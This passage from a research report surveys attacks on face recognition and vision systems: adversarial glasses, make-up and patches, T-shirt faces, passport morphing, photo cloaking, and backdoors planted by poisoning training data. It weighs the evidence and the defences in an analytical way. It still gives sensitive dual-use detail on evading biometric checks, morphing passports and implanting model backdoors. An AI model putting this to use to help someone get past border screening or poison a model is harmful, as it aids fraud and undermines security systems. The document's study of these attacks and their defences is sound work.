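Here A(x, p) is a picture of the attacker wearing the pattern, and c is a simulated change in conditions, such as a turn of the head, a dimmer light or a greater distance. E_c is the average over many such changes, drawn at random. As before, φ gives the embedding, s measures similarity and r is a reference photograph of the attacker. At each step, a program simulates the pattern under a batch of conditions, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average.

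Suppose the match threshold is 0.4. A pattern tuned to a single photograph might cut the similarity score to 0.10 in that photograph but leave it at 0.55 in nine other conditions, so it averages 0.505 and evades recognition in one condition out of ten. The method instead selects a pattern that scores 0.30 in all ten conditions, which is less effective on the original photograph but evades recognition every time.

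This approach produced a famous 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a vision model label it a rifle. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, uses the turtle to introduce the threat and then questions how far it extends to military surveillance. The averaging covers only the conditions the attacker thought to simulate, and the pattern can fail in some of those even when it works well on average.

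### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif's team optimised the colours of printed eyeglass frames over a set of real photographs of the intended wearer, rather than relying only on simulated variation. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras capture badly, and colours that their printer could not produce.

The tests in which people wore the glasses were white-box, meaning the attackers knew the internal workings of the networks they were trying to fool. The researchers had trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143, and both groups included the three researchers who wore the glasses. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

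Evasion succeeded in at least 97% of photographs for five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the standard frames failed every time, but larger frames succeeded in 80% of photographs. The researchers suspected that the smaller network had learned to associate glasses with this wearer, the only one of the ten people it was trained to recognize who wore them in the training pictures.

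Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each network, with success rates from 16% to 100%. When the researchers added a threshold strict enough to stop nearly all accidental false matches, two of the six attempts still worked in every photograph, one worked in 75%, one worked in 48%, and two never worked.

These were closed-set tests, in which evasion succeeded if the system ranked anyone else on the list first. That is easier than staying below the match threshold in a watchlist search. Sharif and colleagues warned that street surveillance, with uncontrolled light and distance, would be harder to mislead. They also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its internals. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries, but the team added the glasses digitally to image files, so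 the result is only weak evidence that worn glasses would fool a camera.

The same group reported more robust and less conspicuous eyeglass frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). On average, the model misidentified wearers as the intended target in about 68% of video frames.

### Worn patterns in black-box tests

An attacker at a border is unlikely to have the agency's model, so black-box tests are more relevant. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) is one of the closest to a watchlist check. It used two cameras to imitate a real-time surveillance system looking for listed people. The system identified participants in 47.57% of frames when they wore no make-up, 33.73% when they wore randomly chosen make-up and 1.22% when they wore make-up designed to mislead it. Because the system missed the person in more than half of the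 frames even without an attack, it was easier to evade than one with a better camera or model would be.

Kaznacheev and colleagues, whose digital tests appear in the previous section, also printed their grey patch and had ten people wear it. The participants walked towards a camera for 60 seconds while moving their heads naturally. The researchers searched two public face collections for the face in each frame, after adding ten reference photographs of each participant to both. ArcFace, the model they had queried to design the patch, ranked a stranger first in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which they had not queried, did so in 92% to 99%, although anything covering the same area easily disrupts that model. The researchers report results from outdoor recordings but describe the trial as indoor when discussing its limitations, so the outdoor figures need some caution.

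Video gives a system many chances to recognise someone. If ArcFace ranks the right person first in 30% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in ten frames is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With the make-up, the rate is 1.22% per frame, so the chance is about 12% in ten frames and 71% in a hundred. The real chances are lower because successive frames are very similar. An agency would also hesitate to act on a single frame, since doing so would produce more false alerts. Still, an attack's success rate per frame can make it look much stronger than it would be against a camera that watches someone for several seconds.

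Borsukiewicz's team at the University of Luxembourg tried to find one face-paint pattern that would work for everybody. They painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, then tested whether ten openly available models recognised two photographs as the same person. The table shows averages for no paint, a random pattern and the most effective pattern, calculated from the study's results for each model.

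| Models | No paint | Random pattern | Most effective pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transformers | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Three convolutional networks trained on real faces | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Two convolutional networks trained on synthetic faces | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| Two versions of FaceNet | 99% | 90% | 52% |

Transformers are a newer type of network than convolutional ones. The team calculated the most effective pattern on one transformer, TransFace, but even that model recognised the painted wearers 91% of the time. The test was black-box for the other nine models.

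Average accuracy across the ten models fell to 26% when the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, but only to 80% when the pattern was painted on real faces. Many published attacks have been tested only on digitally altered images, and this gap is a reason to discount their success rates.

The real test also favoured the models, because the team took all of each person's photographs on the same day in good light. The paint pushed similarity scores towards the threshold, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that it might push more of them across in a search of a very large gallery. An old reference photograph would probably help the wearer in the same way. Several participants reported that Apple's Face ID failed to unlock their phones when their faces were painted, but the team did not measure this.

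### Tests on deployed systems

Few wearable attacks have been tested on commercial systems, which may use unknown models and additional checks. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes a study in which patterns of light projected onto the faces of 50 people misled two open-source systems and a commercial one.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face-recognition camera by displaying a patch on a phone held in front of part of the face. They calculated the patches using three open models and relied on them also working against the camera. Five volunteers, enrolled as authorised users, each tried five patches five times. The better version of the attack prevented correct identification in 56% of trials, compared with 28% for the best of three earlier methods. A blank or randomly patterned screen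 did not prevent identification, so the effect came from the calculated pattern and not just from covering the face.

This is better evidence about real products than a test on ArcFace, but it comes from five people and one unnamed camera. The researchers informed the manufacturer and did not test any proprietary defences. The camera still identified the volunteers correctly in nearly half the trials.

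### Faces printed on T-shirts

Some physical attacks use a printed face instead of a calculated pattern. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested whether a face recognition camera would accept a face printed on someone's chest. In their scenario, an attacker would present a stolen passport at an automated gate while wearing a shirt showing the owner's face, hoping the gate would compare the passport photo with the shirt. The researchers generated 100 faces of people who do not exist and printed each on a white T-shirt. Eight volunteers posed in the shirts in eight ways, with at least two people wearing each shirt, producing 1,608 images.

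For this to work, the face detector must first find the printed face. Three open-source detectors did so at average rates of 99.2% to 100%, depending on the pose. But they also found the wearer's real face in at least 96% of images in seven of the eight poses, including one in which the volunteers wore face masks. In the eighth pose, the volunteers covered their faces with their hands, and the rate fell to 7.6%. A gate that detects two faces might reject the attempt or call an officer.

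The recognition model must then match the printed face to the passport photograph. The researchers cropped the printed faces from the images and compared them with stored pictures, at thresholds where 0.1% of strangers would match. ArcFace matched 98.9% of them when the stored picture was the one on the shirt, and 92.7% when it was a different picture of the same invented person. A commercial product matched 99.6% and 96.7%. These rates don't account for the difficulty of hiding the real face, so the complete attack would succeed less often. The different pictures were also computer-generated variations of one face, which are probably easier to match than a real passport photograph taken years earlier.

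Existing software for detecting presentation attacks performed poorly on the shirts. It usually examines only the cropped face, and its developers had trained it on other artefacts, such as masks and printed photographs. The 2022 study measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of attacks it misses equals the share of genuine images it wrongly flags. This was 24% to 26% for two existing methods and 12.5% for the best of the team's own, which combined depth measurements with a check for unusual-looking faces.

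A simpler method, from *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026), worked much better. It uses the whole picture, with one program drawing a box around each face and another around each person. The detector then measures the vertical distance between the top of the lowest face and the top of the highest person. A real face is near the top of the body, so the distance is small, but a face on a shirt is much further down. The check works whether or not the wearer hides their real face.

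This detector separated 1,608 attack images from 152 genuine images of 19 people without error. However, the images all came from one collection, photographed with one camera against a plain white wall, and the team used the same images to identify the best cut-off. The method also assumes that only one person is in view. That is reasonable in a closed passport gate, but in a crowd the detector could mistake the face of a child standing next to an adult for a face on a shirt. The check would also miss a printed face held up in front of the real one, so the researchers recommend combining it with conventional detection.

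The shirt is less useful against a watchlist camera than against a gate. If the system searches every face it finds, it will still search the wearer's real one. Someone could instead wear a shirt showing a listed person's face to cause false alerts, but this is an inference the team did not test.

### Clothing sold for privacy

Several fashion companies sell clothes with patterns meant to confuse computer vision, and they mostly present them as a response to surveillance that people cannot refuse. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Rachele Didero, founder of the Italian brand Cap_able, points out that people can reject cookies on a website but have no such choice when they walk past a camera. Nicole Scheller of Urban Privacy says that eye-catching clothes can both protect the wearer's identity and draw attention to the issue. Nick Tidball of Vollebak describes the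 clothes as practical and fashionable, and as a public statement.

The clothes can serve their political purpose without defeating every camera, but their protective purpose depends on doing so, and there is little evidence that they can. The same article cites an objection from the technology site Digital Trends that success against one object-detection model in a controlled test does not prove that a garment will defeat face recognition in public. Light and camera position can change the result, and newer software may learn to ignore the pattern. In an academic test that Ibsen's team cites, a patterned T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2, an older person detector, 57% of the time.

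A patterned jumper may stop a person detector from drawing a box around the wearer's body, but it leaves the face uncovered, so a system that looks for faces directly can still find the face and match it. Such clothing may therefore protect better against software that counts or follows people than against a watchlist search. Tidball expects that governments might ban it if it worked.

### Hiding a vehicle from a drone

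The RAND team tested a physical attack at distances closer to those used in military surveillance. A drone filmed a Jeep from altitudes of up to 400 feet as it drove around a remote property, with and without printed patches on the vehicle and along its route. The researchers used three detection models and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. In the real footage, the patches sometimes caused a model to detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but this stopped above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

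A patch is smaller than the vehicle that carries it, so at some distances the camera can make out the vehicle but not the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches might have to be as large as football fields to work at realistic surveillance distances, which would limit them to targets that rarely move. Video is even harder to fool, because even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the model would correctly identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

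Limited knowledge of the classifier hindered attackers less than distance did. In a separate digital test on small photographs of objects, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Knowing only the design helped about as much as knowing only the training data, unlike in the face-recognition tests in *FACESEC*.

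Zhang's team also simulated metal reflectors that hide vehicles from radar imaging. The reflectors reduced a detection model's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and more effective. They did not study decoys meant to cause false alerts. Their drone results are for a vehicle seen from far above, so they don't show that a patch would fail on a face two metres from a camera.

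### What changes when a guard is watching

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that much of the research on defences assumed unrealistic attackers. Many studies allowed only tiny changes to a given image, but they could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker's changes had to be invisible. In one of their examples, a group of banned people on a watchlist wants to get any one of its members into a guarded area. The guards don't know the faces on the list, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and look for suspicious behaviour. The attackers can choose which member to send and use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

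This criticism suggests that researchers have studied too narrow a set of attacks and that an attacker may do well without any mathematics, so it does not show that the systems are safe. If a system misses each listed person 5% of the time, and ten members of a group try independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The system would usually flag nine or ten of them, so the approach only makes sense for people who can accept being caught.

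Gilmer and colleagues also considered a checkpoint where the attacker must pass as a particular authorised person. They thought an attacker would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could also fool the guard, to glasses that fooled only the software. But a good disguise may not fool the software. In a test of custom silicone masks of eight people, cited by Ibsen's team, two commercial systems accepted at most 28.2% of the masks at a threshold that let through 0.1% of strangers, and the masks failed at a threshold ten times stricter. Fooling both the guard and the software is therefore harder than fooling either one, at least for impersonation.

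Most of the successful laboratory attacks would be obvious to an attentive officer. A traveller who wore bold face paint or a patch, or who covered their face with a phone or both hands, would probably attract more attention than one with no disguise. The results therefore apply mainly to unattended doors and street cameras. Automated passport gates are an intermediate case, because staff may watch several from a distance. Ibsen's team notes that a shirt is easier to conceal from those staff than a mask or a printed photograph.

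The eyeglass frames and the natural-looking make-up have the best chance of getting past a supervised checkpoint because they were designed to look ordinary. Only the make-up has been tested on a wearer against a system whose inner workings were hidden from the attacker, and that trial used a testbed rather than a staffed border. Sharif's team left it to later research to test whether people would notice the glasses. Neither method has been shown to get past both a trained officer and a current commercial system.

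None of these studies documents a terrorist suspect using an adversarial patch, make-up, glasses or clothing to mislead image recognition, though Ibsen's team says border authorities have identified printed T-shirts as a possible means of attack. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, since a suspect who evades recognition is not stopped and questioned. Suspects may also have little reason to use these methods, because in most situations covering the face is easier and hides it better. The Luxembourg researchers make this point in defence of publishing their own method.

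## Tampering with the reference photographs

An adversary who corrupts the gallery of reference photographs can evade recognition without covering their face. If the photograph filed under a suspect's name shows somebody else, or a blend of two people, even a very accurate model will return a wrong result. The bad photograph might come from a passport application, an armed group's own publications or pictures posted online. An insider, or a contractor with access to identity images, could also replace a photograph directly.

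### How one photograph matches two people

A morph blends two people's faces into one photograph that can match both. Suppose that a and b are the embeddings of the two people, and that the morph's embedding m lies exactly halfway between them. Its cosine similarity to each person is then

s(m, a) = s(m, b) = √((1 + s(a, b)) / 2)

Unrelated faces have a similarity near 0, so the morph scores about 0.71 against both original photographs. The score at a border would be lower, because a new photograph never has quite the same embedding as an old one. If two photographs of the same person typically score 0.7, the morph would score roughly 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, against a new photograph of either person. Both people would pass a threshold of 0.4, while a stranger would score near 0 and fail.

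No embedding can score higher than this formula allows against both people at once, so a blend that favours one person loses similarity to the other. If the morph lay 30 degrees from one person and 60 degrees from the other, new photographs of them would score about 0.61 and 0.35, and only the first would pass. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) therefore reports separately how often a morph matches the person it resembles more and how often it matches the person it resembles less.

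A threshold of 0.6 would stop the evenly blended morph in this example, but it would also reject honest travellers whose faces had changed since their passport photograph. Improvements in general accuracy have not solved this problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that five leading developers' miss rates fell markedly over seven years, while their resistance to morphs improved little if at all. One likely reason is that an algorithm built to tolerate ageing and poor lighting will also accept a face that only partly matches.

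### Morphs in real passports

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with a story about a man wanted by the police who asks a friend to help him fly abroad. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a morph of both their faces. The photograph looks enough like the friend for the office to issue a genuine passport, which the wanted man then uses. The University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* credits this work with first demonstrating that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to morphs.

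The passport carries the friend's name, so checking that name against a watchlist finds nothing. The automated gate compares the traveller with a photograph that is partly of him, and lets him through. But because the morph does not change the traveller's own face, a camera that searched his live image against a watchlist could still find him if the agency held a genuine photograph of him.

According to Busch (2022), in *Face Image Morphing*, activists in 2018 blended a photograph of one of their members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. A passport office accepted the morph and issued an authentic German passport.

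Smugglers were selling the method by 2020. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry described the cases at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). Passengers had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each to travel on Slovenian passports and seek refugee status in Canada. Several on one flight had already passed through automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them. Busch reports airport police in Ljubljana detected more than 40 cases in 12 months, and that the customers were Albanian citizens travelling through Vienna and Warsaw.

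Torkar wrote in answers published by NIST (2022) that the crime group started with its customers and looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled each of them. He also wrote that investigators obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints on the chips matched the real owners, which helped them prosecute a Slovenian owner. A fingerprint check at the border would therefore probably have exposed the travellers, who had passed the face check.

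Nobody knows how common morphs are. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports more than 1,000 cases found around Europe but doesn't say who counted them. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries by iMARS, a European research project on manipulated identity photographs. About half the agencies had never found a morph, and the others had found between one and five each. That is about 50 cases at most, barely more than the Ljubljana airport police found in a year. The totals probably depend on how hard each agency looks for morphs.

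Suspected AI-made morphs have also appeared in real online applications for Australian travel authorisations, according to Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*. None of these accounts identifies a terrorist suspect who used a morph, but the method would work the same way for someone on a watchlist.

### How well software and officers detect morphs

A passport office that receives only one photograph has to use a single-image detector, which looks for traces of blending. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate.

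Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detection algorithms generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The University of Bologna's algorithm missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method, but many more after the researchers had printed and scanned them. This weakness matters because many passport offices scan printed photographs they receive by post.

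By August 2025, NIST was reporting that the best single-image detectors, if trained on examples from the software that made the morphs, caught up to 100% of them at the same 1% false detection rate. Detection could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% across different morphing software.

Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop in May 2026 that one leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred. As with watchlist alerts, most flags would be false. Assuming one passenger in 10,000 carried a morph, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs among a million passengers and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest travellers. Biometric Update reports that Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases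 afterwards.

Detectors still have trouble with some kinds of morph. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tested written prompts that instruct an AI model to look for morphs. With the best prompt, the model caught all 80 morphs of two kinds but missed 23 of 40 made by an older technique, which blends faces around matching landmarks. An overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which morphs the testers included.

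An agency that already has a face-search system can use it to look for morphs when someone renews a document. According to Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a genuine new photograph should match the applicant's earlier ones with very high scores. A morph should produce lower, though still high, scores and may also bring up the second person if that person is in the database. The embedding example shows why, since the morph scores about 0.5 against each person rather than 0.7 against one.

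People are not much better at this than the software. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026) describes a study of 572 participants who judged whether document photographs were genuine. When they had a trusted live photograph for comparison, border guards were right 64.7% of the time and face-comparison experts 72.6%. Guessing would score 50%. Everyone did worse with only the document photograph. The most senior document examiners beat their most junior colleagues by about 8 percentage points.

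Warning people about morphs helps only a little. In a study described in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as photographs of the fraudster, and explaining the attack to them improved their performance by 10%. Officers may do worse at work than in such experiments. In the discussion published by NIST, Una Kelly pointed out that participants might perform differently if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the photographs were morphs.

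### Taking the photograph at enrolment

Stopping applicants from supplying a morph in the first place is more reliable. Ngan and Grother recommend attended live enrolment, in which a trusted official photographs the applicant in person. To spare people long journeys, an agency can authorise trained photographers at town halls or post offices to send the pictures directly and securely. Unattended photo booths offer less protection and need safeguards against tampering with the file and against someone holding a picture up to the lens.

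Germany has adopted a law requiring passport applicants to have their photograph taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. Such a law doesn't remove morphs from passports already in circulation, and border officers must still accept documents from countries with weaker rules. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use attended enrolment. This would reduce false alarms without weakening the check on higher-risk documents.

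### Photographs that the adversary publishes

Agencies can't use live enrolment to get reference photographs of people who have never applied for a document. They may have to use whatever pictures they can find, as in Operation Shams II, where INTERPOL collected faces from jihadist groups' own publications. A group whose pictures enter a gallery has some influence over its contents. The possibilities below are inferred from how galleries work, not from a documented attack.

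A group could stage a picture that makes an outsider look like a fighter, or publish one member's photograph under another's name. It could alter a real fighter's picture so that its embedding lies far from that of the person's true face, and a border camera would later fail to make the match. It could also publish generated faces of people who don't exist, which would waste analysts' time and cause false alerts. At a false match rate of one in a million, 1,000 invented faces would add about 1,000 false alerts for every million travellers searched, doubling the number in the earlier border example.

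A group that wants to protect a fighter has easier options, such as covering the fighter's face or not publishing the picture. Fake members could also damage the group's credibility with recruits. Tampering is more plausible as a way to bring suspicion on a rival or a suspected informer.

Ordinary filtering would catch little of this tampering. Removing duplicate and blurred pictures does not show whether a face is real or correctly named. A generated portrait may be sharp and well lit, so a quality filter would tend to keep it. Software trained to recognise generated or altered images would catch some, though the NIST results on morphs suggest that it could do badly on methods it was not trained on. If an agency holds several photographs under one name, it can look for one whose embedding lies far from the others, but this works only if most of them are genuine.

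A staged photograph of a real person would pass all of these checks because nothing is wrong with the image. To confirm who the person is and what they did, the agency would need evidence that the group did not control, such as a passport or arrest photograph, a witness or captured records. Until it has that, it could keep the face as a lead for analysts, outside the gallery that triggers border alerts.

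### Cloaking photographs for privacy

Privacy researchers have built tools that corrupt reference photographs on purpose, to protect people from companies that collect their pictures without permission. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a program that makes faint changes, called a cloak, to a person's photographs before they post them. The program chooses a photograph x_T of somebody who looks very different, and then looks for the change δ to the user's photograph x that solves

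minimise D(φ(x_T), φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ

Here φ gives the embedding, D is the distance between two embeddings, |δ| measures how noticeable the change is, and ρ is the largest change the program allows. This resembles the impersonation attack described earlier, but the altered picture serves as the reference instead of the probe. A recogniser that learns from the cloaked photographs associates the user's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a street camera later takes an unaltered picture of the user, its embedding lies far from that region, and the system identifies the user as somebody else.

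Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection regardless of how the tracker trained its model, and 100% in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Protection stayed above 80% when half of the photographs the tracker collected were uncloaked, provided the user also posted pictures under an extra identity created for the purpose.

The case for such tools is strong. Clearview AI had gathered more than 3 billion online photographs without the consent of the people in them, and the researchers point out that a stalker could use face recognition to find someone's name and social media profiles from a single snapshot. People can't opt out of a search they don't know about, but they can cloak their own photographs without waiting for a company or a government to act. Users had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

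*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that altering photographs cannot give lasting protection. A user can alter a photograph before posting it, but cannot change a copy that someone else has collected. The company holding that copy can try any later model on it, so the alteration has to mislead every future recogniser.

The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, cloaking all the reference photographs of one person at a time. An ordinary recogniser misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. They then ran the publicly available cloaking tools on other people's photographs and trained the recogniser to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. After that, it misidentified cloaked users no more often than unprotected users.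 A separate detector found 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked.

Waiting for a better model also worked. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the model it had been designed against. An updated version misled several more, but failed against MagFace, a recogniser released in March 2021. LowKey, a rival cloaking tool, still misled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the team built from OpenAI's CLIP. Users could not regain protection by switching to a newer cloak, either. When half of a person's photographs carried the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, a model that the new cloak could mislead when used on its own misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

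The two teams also disagree about how much damage an uncloaked photograph does. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single one could greatly reduce cloaking's protection. Their recogniser returned the name on the closest reference photograph, so one good reference could be enough to identify someone. They consider this method more representative of large face-search systems than a model trained on a fixed list of people, which Shan's team had used. In schemes such as *FoggySight* (2020), people cooperate to protect one another's photographs, but Radiya-Dixit's team argues that this cannot help anyone whose unaltered pictures are already online.

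The experiments used carefully prepared photographs and only one cloaked person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. They also counted only the top match, which made the cloaks look more effective, since police might look through 50 candidates. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these details. Radiya-Dixit's team concludes that people need legal limits on face recognition, and warns that a false sense of security could lead cautious users to post photographs they would otherwise keep private.

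These results mean that cloaked photographs are mostly a temporary problem for a watchlist. An agency that keeps the original files, not just the embeddings, can process them again whenever it upgrades its model. The agency may also hold a visa or arrest photograph that the suspect never had a chance to alter. The attacker has the advantage when the altered image is the probe, because the agency has to choose its model first and the attacker can adapt to it.

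### A missed suspect and an innocent person in the gallery

A missed suspect may go on to kill people. But a suspect missed at one camera may still be identified at another, or by officers who have a name, a fingerprint or a tip.

An innocent person whose photograph is filed under a suspect's name faces the same error at every camera that uses the gallery. With the 5% miss rate assumed in the earlier border example, someone who crossed the border 20 times a year could expect about 19 alerts a year. At the 0.1% false-alert rate, an ordinary traveller making the same trips would expect one alert every 50 years. Raising the threshold or buying a better model would not solve the problem, because the system has correctly matched the person to the photograph on file. An officer who compared the two faces would also correctly conclude that they belong to the same person.

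An innocent person enrolled under a suspect's name would probably appear first in the search results, with a high score. Police have arrested people on much weaker evidence. Police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams after an examiner picked the ninth of 243 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). That was a false match and did not involve a tampered gallery.

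A wrong reference photograph can cause both false alerts and missed suspects, whereas changing the match threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the wrong photograph is the only one on file, the system flags the innocent person and misses the real suspect. Agencies therefore have good reason to require stronger evidence before adding a face to a watchlist than before searching for one, and to record where each photograph came from so that they can find and correct every copy.

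## Altering the model through its training data or its weights

A recognition system can give a wrong answer if someone has corrupted its model, even when the gallery is correct and the traveller is undisguised. An attacker would usually do this with a backdoor, also called a trojan. A backdoored model handles everything except the attacker's chosen inputs normally, so it can pass the accuracy tests an agency runs before accepting it.

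Poisoned training images usually tie the model's errors to a trigger, such as a pair of glasses, which somebody has to wear or place in the scene. A change to the weights can instead tie the errors to one person's natural face, so that person doesn't have to wear or do anything.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

*The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, describes a hypothetical model that sorts people in images into possible soldiers and civilians by checking for fatigues. An adversary could train the model to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the trigger, and the adversary's fighters can decide when to wear it.

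Let f be the honest model, g the backdoored one, T(x) the image x with the trigger added, and t the answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs both of these to hold for nearly every image:

g(x) = f(x) when x has no trigger

g(T(x)) = t

Researchers measure the first condition as accuracy on ordinary images and the second as the attack success rate. An agency that doesn't know the trigger can measure only the accuracy.

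IARPA points out that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would notice the errors. If one ordinary picture in 10,000 showed the patch, a test on 5,000 pictures would have about a 61% chance of including no picture with the patch. If the test did include one, the mistake would lower the measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, which would look like chance.

### How mislabelled pictures create a trigger

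The program that trains a model can't detect false labels. If someone adds pictures of soldiers with patches and labels them "civilian", training will favour weights that fit both the false examples and the correctly labelled ones.

A much simplified version of IARPA's model shows the result. Let F be 1 if a person wears fatigues and 0 otherwise, let P be 1 if the person has a patch and 0 otherwise, and let the model answer "soldier" when this score is positive:

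score = −2 + 4F − 4P

A soldier in fatigues without a patch scores 2, and a civilian in ordinary clothes scores −2, so the model labels both correctly. Adding a patch lowers the soldier's score to −2, and the model labels the soldier a civilian. These weights fit every picture in the poisoned training set. Without the false examples, nothing in the training set would have led the model to count a patch as evidence that someone is a civilian.

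The poisoning works less well if the training data also include many correctly labelled pictures of soldiers with patches, because no weight for P can then fit both these and the poisoned pictures. This is another reason for an attacker to prefer a rare trigger. A real network must also learn to find the patch among the pixels, but large networks usually have enough spare capacity to do so.

### The first demonstrations in 2017

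In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what could happen when a customer pays someone else to train a network. They first tested handwritten digits with a trigger in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to produce the chosen wrong answer. Errors on digits without the trigger rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned.

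The team then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, using a small sticker as the trigger for the backdoor. Three backdoored versions classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office after putting a sticker on it, and a backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

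The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded the model and never seen the poisoned data might do. The new detector recognised 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a detector adapted from a model without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor no longer forced one particular answer, but it still caused extra mistakes.

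Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, applied the idea to faces and used far less poisoned data. Their attacker could only add some labelled images to the training set, and knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The training set held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

The simplest version of the attack made the model identify one particular photograph as somebody else by adding five slightly varied copies of it, labeled with the wrong name, to the training data. It succeeded in all ten repetitions of the experiment. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the mislabeled copies.

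A second version made the model identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the training set, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) later reproduced a sunglasses backdoor of this kind, with a 100% attack success rate and 97.8% accuracy on ordinary faces.

The poisoned images might be easier to find than the figure of 0.01% suggests. The training set had an average of about 470 images per person, so 57 false ones would make up roughly a ninth of the pictures under the target's name. Someone who looked through that person's pictures would have a fair chance of noticing them, unless the trigger was faint. Chen and colleagues tested fainter glasses in the poisoned images. With 57 images, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time using one design,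 but only 7.25% of the time using another.

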